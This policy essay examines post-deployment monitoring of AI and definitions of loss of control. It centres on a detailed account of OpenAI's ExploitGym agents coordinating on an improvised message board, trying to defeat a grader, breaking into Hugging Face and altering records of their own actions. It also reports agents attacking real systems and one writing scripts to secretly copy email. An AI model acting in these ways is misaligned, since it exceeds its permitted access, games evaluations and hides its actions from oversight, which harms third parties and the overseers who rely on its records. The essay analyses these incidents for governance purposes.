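# Monitoring deployed AI for shared risks: modified open-weight models, colluding agents and loss of control

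## What post-deployment monitoring means and why the risks cross borders

Post-deployment monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means collecting and judging evidence about how an AI system behaves, how people change it and what they use it for, after its developer has released it or put it into use. Testing before release is now common, but monitoring afterwards is a newer practice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that validated methods and a common vocabulary were only beginning to form.

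Post-deployment monitoring could catch some risks that cross borders. People alter copies of models that anyone can download. AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, may cooperate in ways nobody authorised. A system may also act outside human control or try to copy itself to other machines. These risks depend on what a model is made of and who holds it.

### Weights, models and agents

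Today's general-purpose AI systems rest on neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. To train a network, engineers repeatedly show it examples, measure its errors and adjust its billions of weights to reduce them. The resulting model is stored as a very large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware or train it further.

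The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it its broad knowledge. The third stage is post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. Developers usually alternate post-training with testing until the model meets their specifications. In the fourth stage, they join the model to other software, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful requests. If they add tools, a memory and code that lets the model plan its next step, they have built an agent. The fifth stage is deployment, which can be external (customers or the public use the system) or internal (the company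 uses it for its own coding or research). The sixth is monitoring and updating. The stages overlap, and internal deployment can begin before a public release or go on without one.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, yet some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger one. Far more people can therefore afford to modify a model than to build one, provided they have access to its weights.

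A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can keep records, cut off an account or correct a fault for everybody at once. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but on machines they control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The label "open source" rarely fits, because the developer often holds back the training code and data. A derivative model is one made by changing another model, whether by further training, merging or compression. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so a capability now available only through a company's servers may be on private computers fairly soon.

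### What a test can show

A test before release samples a model's behaviour under conditions the tester chose, and it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it even once, while ten million tasks from customers would produce it about a hundred times. The developer also learns little from repeating a single task, since an agent may do it differently the second time, as Rao and colleagues point out.

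Running more tests narrows that gap but does less about the conditions themselves. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, observe that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can anticipate every use, such as an encounter between two AI systems. A good test result may also mislead. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

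Models can change after they are tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, with no intention of making them dangerous. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Closed models also change whenever their owners update them. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that current rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" but do not clearly specify when a developer must disclose such a change or test again.

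Monitoring after deployment can show which altered copies of a system exist, what people do with them, how agents with different owners interact, and whether safeguards hold up against daily attacks by users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. That comparison is only useful if the analysis was sound, so monitoring works best when it follows good testing. Testing also has a clear advantage over monitoring, because a tester can deliberately provoke a rare and dangerous situation in a sealed setting, while a monitor has to wait for it to happen.

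Much existing work on monitoring is too narrow for cross-border risks. Rao and colleagues sort the field into six questions, including whether a system still works as intended, whether it resists attack and whether it complies with the law. Each question concerns one system and the parts it interacts with directly. They leave out how models spread through society to keep the subject manageable. But monitoring altered copies depends above all on knowing how they spread, and owners who each see only their own agents may not be able to detect collusion. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) reach a similar conclusion about European law in *Regulating AI Agents*: when agents from different makers interact, governing them requires information that no single company can collect.

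### How drug safety and aviation watch products in use

Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, because trials enrol a limited number of selected patients and the public differs from them. This practice is called pharmacovigilance. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts it to AI, with separate baselines for different groups of users. Long sessions that look like healthy interest among adults may be a sign of dependency among adolescents, and an average across all users would hide this.

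Aviation safety relies more on investigating single events. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes aviation's mandatory occurrence reporting as one of its models. Under this system, people in the industry must report dangerous events, and authorities share what they learn. Specialist teams then investigate, and the US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a detailed record. Volunteers have built AI incident databases in imitation, but these have no such investigators, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes. They also mix cases from many unrelated industries.

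In both precedents, the safety benefit of reporting seems to depend on the capacity to act on reports, so reporting alone may not be enough. Stein and Dunlop report that accident investigation sharply cut transport deaths only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when paired with standard corrective actions.

The comparison with aircraft and medicines holds up fairly well for closed models. A provider can withdraw a faulty model from every customer in an afternoon, which is more than an aircraft maker can do. The comparison fails once the weights leave the provider. An airliner has a serial number and a registered owner, and a medicine has a batch number, but a downloaded model may have no identifier that survives modification. Copying it takes only a disk, not a factory. Users of open-weight models also routinely modify them and pass the new versions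 to strangers, often for good purposes, which patients do not do with pills. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a government can regulate pesticides, building codes and seat belts within its own territory, but that computing is not confined by such borders.

Clinical trials have endpoints and aircraft have airworthiness standards, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* acknowledges that experts still disagree about what an AI evaluation should measure, and that the technology is changing quickly.

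### In what sense the risks are shared

Suppose a company in country A tests a model and publishes its weights. A freight broker in country B downloads them and fine-tunes the model to bargain harder, removing some refusals that got in the way. The broker then runs the model as an agent with a web browser, instructing it only to get the broker's cargo loaded early. The agent finds a weakness in the booking system of a port in country C, where other shippers' agents also trade loading slots. It moves rivals' containers down the queue and begins regularly swapping slots with one other firm's agent, which shuts everyone else out.

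The developer in A has no record of this, because the model never ran on its servers. The broker's logs in B show that the job was completed successfully. Technicians at the port in C see odd bookings from a foreign address but cannot tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI model made them, let alone which model. Each country has part of the evidence, and no part looks alarming by itself.

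The risks in this case are shared in three ways. First, the developer in A cannot recall the model. A hosting site can take the file down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. A decision to publish in one country is therefore permanent and made on behalf of all the others. Second, the two agents deal with each other on a common network but have different owners, perhaps under different laws, so neither owner's records are enough to explain those dealings. Third, the intrusion itself crosses a border, because the agent runs on a computer in B and breaks into one in C.

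A national regulator can deal with some AI failures alone, such as a bank's closed chatbot misleading the bank's own customers. International arrangements also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues point to lost sovereignty, fewer chances for countries to try different rules, and slow negotiation among governments that want different things. The case for a shared monitor is strongest where the country that suffers the harm lacks both the evidence and the power to stop it, as C does here.

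### The tasks a monitor might have

People who call for a monitor can have quite different jobs in mind. In a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates monitoring, verification and enforcement. Aviation practice suggests two more jobs, warning and investigation. All five require different powers, so it helps to consider them separately.

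Observing means gathering signals, such as reports from companies, complaints from victims and records of which models people download. In the freight case, an observer would want the port's complaint and the broker's logs in the same place. Verifying means checking whether a claim is true, for instance that the agent in B runs on a derivative of A's model, or that a company has fixed a problem it reported as fixed. Verifiers need access to the systems and some independence from their owners. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that evaluators must be financially independent, because those funded by the companies they judge reproduce the companies' own conflicts of interest.

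Warnings have to be fast. Other ports would want to hear about the weakness before anyone knows its cause, so a body that issues warnings must accept that some will prove wrong. Investigation is slower and looks for the cause, which requires preserved logs, the modified weights and people willing to talk. Enforcement means compelling someone to act, which only a body with legal authority can do. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the related market-surveillance rules, authorities can inspect premises without notice, take samples for reverse-engineering, order a system off the market and impose fines. Even these powers would not erase a copy of the system stored on another continent.

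One body does not have to do all five. In the United States, the agency that investigates air accidents is separate from the one that can ground aircraft. An international AI monitor could likewise use voluntary reports to observe and warn, and leave enforcement to national governments. Current proposals differ on whether to divide the work this way.

Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rest on commercial technology in use today. But the readiness ratings assume a cooperative operator and users of low to medium skill, and Ansari rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a capable state. Ansari also bases the ratings on the services of large commercial providers and treats models that people run on their own hardware, such as the freight broker's, as a gap in coverage. The ratings are largely one author's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of the twenty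 agreed exactly on five and differed by a single step on the other two.

### When the watching should begin

A monitoring body should start work before public release, even though the term "post-deployment" suggests it can wait. Much of the 2026 evidence about agents that overstepped their limits comes from developers' own tests and internal use, and a body that started on release day would have missed it.

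Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation", which plausibly includes a company's internal coding agent but excludes a test run. But if the test environment has a working path to the internet, an agent inside it can reach a stranger's computer as easily as a released product can, so the definition leaves out some systems that pose the same risk to outsiders.

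Outsiders also see least of the AI systems that companies use internally. Bengio and colleagues write that people outside the companies neither use nor understand these systems, and that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Ansari cites one legal reading that the EU AI Act covers internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out what the duties mean for a system in daily operation. Biosecurity offers a firmer precedent for regulating internal use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that biosecurity rules govern laboratory research whether or not a product ever leaves the laboratory.

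One fair objection to monitoring this early is that developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a rule that treated every alarming result as a reportable event would punish the companies that test most thoroughly. An agent's misbehaviour inside a sealed test is a finding for its developer, but it becomes a different kind of event once the agent's actions reach computers that belong to someone else, who may be in another country and know nothing of the test.

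## The 2026 agent incidents and how they came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public download. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took another week to connect the break-in with its own test. As with the freight broker and the port, each company held part of the evidence. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records.

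### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that the attack worked. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to this account, agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

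OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its products allow. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

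Some of the tasks had no legitimate solution because the specified weakness could not be exploited. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI writes in its own technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since impossible tasks should be among the unsolved ones. By either figure, a large number of agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. Of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another, 93% were unsolved ones.

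### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note requesting it. The note was in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the same service, and around that time an OpenAI team saw part of what was happening.

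On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the volume of traffic caused an outage of the service on 4 July. OpenAI then found the takeover, rebuilt the service, reported the flaw to the service's maker, JFrog, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

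OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that agents were communicating on this scale. On 27 June, its monitoring alerted the right people, who correctly identified the source. But they treated the incident as a technical fault in a test and did not have to tell anyone with a wider view.

### How the message board grew into an attack

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same package service and left a request for help where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

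Investigators base their claims about what an agent believed on its chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. These texts show that the agents were looking for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found one in under four hours. The method produced the correct flag for any task without solving it. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would examine their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

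OpenAI ran no such check. METR points out that the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat a grader that did not exist, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The work became fairly organised. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and divided the problem into projects. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents set up mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, but the rules did not always work. In one case an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others, and designated recruiters pressed agents with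 little working time left to volunteer. Whether this was collusion depends on the definition, but it was clearly cooperation that OpenAI had not authorised.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release internal data, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. Around 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

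The agents' chains of thought show that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, mostly reasoning that it would help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, according to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong.

OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and a computing environment belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

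At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators, and the attack lost most of its force. Nobody has explained why they stopped. METR suspects that some external process ended their runs, but it does not know which one, or how far the agents would have gone otherwise.

### Who noticed first

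Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion publicly three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by autonomous agents, said the model behind them was unknown and reported that the company had informed law enforcement.

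Investigators at Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish analysing an attack from planning one. The investigators instead used an open-weight model on their own machines. An international monitor would probably face the same obstacle, and would need either special access to closed models or a capable model of its own.

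OpenAI learned of the intrusion from public reports. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to ExploitGym. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of them ran on a different unreleased model. These agents had used keys and code left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator access, so controlling later agents also required removing what earlier agents had left.

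OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the following day.

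The match depended on two companies voluntarily sharing information, and on the agents leaving recognisable credentials behind. If Hugging Face had been a smaller company without a security team, OpenAI might have found the files but no published report of an intrusion to match them to.

### What the investigators concluded

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and METR and Redwood published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reports agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks online. Hugging Face had reached a similar view in its own timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked,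 and that stealing answers was secondary.

METR's account seems more convincing, because many of the agents had already decided that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no answer to steal. If METR is right, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have removed the temptation, as it would have if the agents had only been after answers.

OpenAI adds an explanation based on training, which METR did not examine. During training, a model receives a reward for completing a task, and OpenAI found cases in which it had rewarded models for cheating or tampering with the test environment. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing both became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In rare cases, agents had also learned to improvise channels to communicate with one another. OpenAI found much of this by reviewing old records after the breach.

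Both reports deal with concealment. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and that about 7% managed it in small experiments. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader. OpenAI likewise saw little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September that may have led some readers to think the concealment was broader. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel says that the agents went to "extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" of cheating. This fairly describes the agents' effort, but they were hiding the evidence from grading software.

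The panel's larger finding is that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and alert response failed together. It also warns, as Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports, that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today. The unexplained halt on 12 July gives the warning some support, since it slowed the attack more than any recorded human decision did. Whether the incident was itself a loss of control depends on how the term is defined.

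These reports have limits as evidence. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text, although METR states that no important omission went unmarked. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. There was too much material for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and says it cannot rule out that they were deceptive.

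METR's investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. One reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. The terms left OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June outside METR's scope, so the public account of it comes only from OpenAI.

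### Incidents at other organisations

Other developers' agents have also taken unsanctioned actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic disclosed incidents in July and October, and Google and Meta have confirmed cases. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the Hugging Face breach entirely to one research model with unusual training.

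The Australian incident involved the online portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. It happened on 18 June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September.

An earlier case involved a coding agent in ordinary use. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region of mainland China.

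The two accounts are more compatible than Amazon's reply suggests. An agent can only delete what its permissions allow, so wrong permissions may well have been the underlying fault, but whether the agent should have chosen deletion is a separate question. A monitor that excluded cases attributed to "user error" would lose many of the cases it most needs, because nearly every agent incident involves a permission that somebody should not have granted. The Hugging Face breach would be hard to include under that rule, because OpenAI had issued its agents shared credentials for the package service.

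### Why these counts are not failure rates

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 don't show that agents misbehave about 8% of the time, because testers often set out to provoke trouble. ExploitGym even instructs agents to attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when given the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. This result is preliminary and OpenAI has the most to gain from it, but a large difference is plausible. A rate measured without safeguards is weak evidence of how often a product with them will misbehave.

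The totals also depend on what is counted. The Hugging Face breach was one incident involving about 700 agents, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 recorded actions. AISI's figure could be 19 or 10, depending on the unit. Comparing companies would require a common unit and the number of agents that ran without incident. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but it withheld some figures from METR's published report as commercially sensitive.

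Companies also choose what to look for and what to disclose. OpenAI discovered the extent of its agents' improvised communication only because the breach made it search millions of old records. A developer may have no known incidents only because it has never done a similar search.

### How long discovery took

The dates in these cases are more useful to a monitor than the counts. The table shows how long after each event a particular party learned of it. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

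| Event | Date of event | Who learned of it, and how | Date they learned | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board in OpenAI's training runs | 12 May | An OpenAI team, by observing agents | about 26 May | about 14 |
| Same | 12 May | The public, from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | 5 August | 85 |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after an outage and an alert | 5 July | 9 |
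| Flaw behind the takeover | 26 June | JFrog, from OpenAI | 6 July | 10 |
| Breach of Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face, from its own monitoring | by 13 July | 2 |
| Same | 11 July | The public, from Hugging Face | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI's part in the breach | 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing credentials | 20 July | 9 |
| Same | 11 July | The public, from OpenAI | 21 July | 10 |
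| Medicare portal incident | 18 June | The Australian government | 10 September | 84 |
| AWS outage | December 2025 | The public, from the Financial Times | February | about 60 |

Press reports give other figures for the Hugging Face case, mostly because they count from different events. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) says that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident. OpenAI's report supports this if one counts from 8 May, 64 days before the breach, when an agent with a blocked task first tried to get past its network restrictions. The first message asking other agents for help came 60 days before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the interval in weeks, which fits the dates when OpenAI's staff saw signs of the behaviour, in late May (about 46 days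 before the breach) and on 27 June (14 days before).

The reported length of the attack varies in the same way. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, runs from the agents' first action on 9 July to their last on 13 July, about four and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise itself from 11 July. If we count from the first action, Hugging Face took more than twice as long to shut the agents out as the table suggests.

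The delay in the Medicare case, from 18 June to 10 September, was 84 days. That total alone doesn't explain the delay, because it combines the time before the agent's operator found out with the time it then took to inform the Australian government. A reporting deadline could have prevented most of the delay if the operator knew in June, but almost none of it if the operator found out only in September. In that case, the remedy would have been better monitoring.

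OpenAI informed Hugging Face a day after the alert of 19 July, so for nearly all of the nine-day delay it did not know about the breach. A reporting deadline that started with the alert of 27 June, however, could have brought the message board to outside attention two weeks before the breach.

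## What counts as loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, his example was the July breach, in which agents took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. John Thickstun, a machine learning researcher at Cornell University, warns against treating every such incident as "rogue AI". In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, he says the story of AI rapidly outgrowing human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass".

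Russell and Thickstun can both be right, because Russell is talking about two companies' machines over a few days, and Thickstun about humanity's long-term control over AI. But a body that collects reports of loss of control has to decide which of these to count, and the official definitions differ a good deal.

### The definitions in use

The broadest definition comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Hindustan Times calls this a practical threshold, although the definition contains no number. If a company can stop its agents 99 times out of 100, whether its control is reliable depends on what they might do the hundredth time. The definition also describes a condition that can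 last for months before anything visibly goes wrong.

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test agents. The guidance defines an event, the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI. To count, the actions must compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

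The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a category of risk for developers to assess. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the Code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The UN panel's definition is similar but concerns a system rather than a model. The difference matters for agents, because a model that is easy to stop in a chat window can be hard to stop once somebody has given it credentials and a network connection.

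The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control much more narrowly, as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set out when companies must file a report, so their definitions depend heavily on how much harm an event did or could do.

### When an act is uninstructed

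Of these definitions, only the American agencies' depends entirely on whether somebody told the agent to act. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's email opens a message containing an attacker's hidden command to forward the firm's contracts, and the agent obeys. Security specialists call this a prompt injection. The agencies count the forwarding as instructed, because an adversary directed it, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour planted deliberately. Both cases may still be cybersecurity incidents, and a single event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

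The rule is useful for choosing remedies, because an agent that was tricked needs better protection from attackers, while one that broke its limits unprompted may need different training. But it would cause problems as a condition for accepting reports. By 13 July, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not whether somebody had sent it, because only OpenAI had the instructions. A monitor that accepted reports only of uninstructed acts would have had to turn Hugging Face away for about a week. Victims therefore need to be able to report an incident without saying whether the agent was instructed.

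It is also unclear how to treat agents that instruct one another, as when agents assigned each other work in the Hugging Face case. If another agent can be an "adversarial source", then most of the agents that joined the attack acted on instructions and only a few caused the incident. The phrase "one or more SI agents" suggests a better reading: treat the agents as a single group and ask whether any person outside it gave the order.

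The US definition refers to limits that the operator imposed. The freight broker in the earlier example told its agent only to get cargo loaded early. The port had rules about its booking system, but the broker had set none, so it could argue that its agent breached no limit under this definition. The agencies partly address this problem by including "implicit" policies, and a reasonable investigator would say that every operator implicitly forbids its agent to break into a port's systems. Still, an operator who writes down fewer limits will have fewer obvious incidents to report.

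Anthropic's July disclosures are harder to classify. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a report by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes them. Anthropic's prompts told its model Claude that it was in a simulated environment without internet access and asked it to find a flag. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude to carry out an attack, but not against those organisations. On one run, Claude reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, decided that the environment was staged, and went ahead. The case probably counts as a control incident because the simulation was an implicit boundary, but one could easily argue the opposite.

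A focus on uninstructed acts also misses slow losses of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss, which can happen when people have depended on AI for so long that they can no longer manage without it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version that came up in interviews with 14 experts. As agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This can happen without any agent breaking a rule. The UN panel's definition covers it, unlike the US one, although it is hard to see what a company would report about it.

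### Whether anyone must be hurt

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: interference with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

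California received no mandatory report of the Hugging Face breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The officials seem to be right about the three harm provisions. The breach injured nobody, and Scientific American described the damage disclosed in its first weeks as limited. The deception provision is harder to judge, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of what they had done. The statute's exception for evaluations does not clearly settle the question. It is narrower than Mission Local suggests in writing that the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation, and ExploitGym tests hacking,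 not deception. A better argument for the officials' view is that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader they had imagined, and it is doubtful that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, which is a weakness in a reporting rule that the company applies to itself.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California's lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking incidents so that companies need to report them only when physical harm occurs, while New York's bill, the RAISE Act, required a report even when there was only a potential for serious harm. Under that bill, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that moved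 it closer to California's law, so the test that applies from January 2027 may be narrower than the original bill's.

The US agencies count a breach of limits as a full control incident even if it causes no harm, so an agent that escapes its sandbox and does nothing outside has already caused one. Under their definition, a near miss is a breach that almost happened, whereas in aviation it is typically a collision that almost happened. By this standard, OpenAI had a control incident on 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights over its package service, two weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed by it.

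A possible near miss came to light on 18 November. After a reset of its context (the working text a model can draw on), an OpenAI agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them. Whether there was a foreseeable risk of an incident depends on why it didn't run them. If the agent had access to a working mail system and moved on to something else, this was a near miss. If it could not send email, OpenAI still learned something worrying about the model, but the risk of an incident was small.

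### Tests, internal use and the length of the loss

The American guidance explicitly covers agents in development, evaluation and use, whether or not an outside party is affected. The UN panel's definition does not mention the setting, and the panel applied its analysis to a test. The legal rules are less consistent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities of a breach that California did not require it to report. Kara recommends that EU and US state reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

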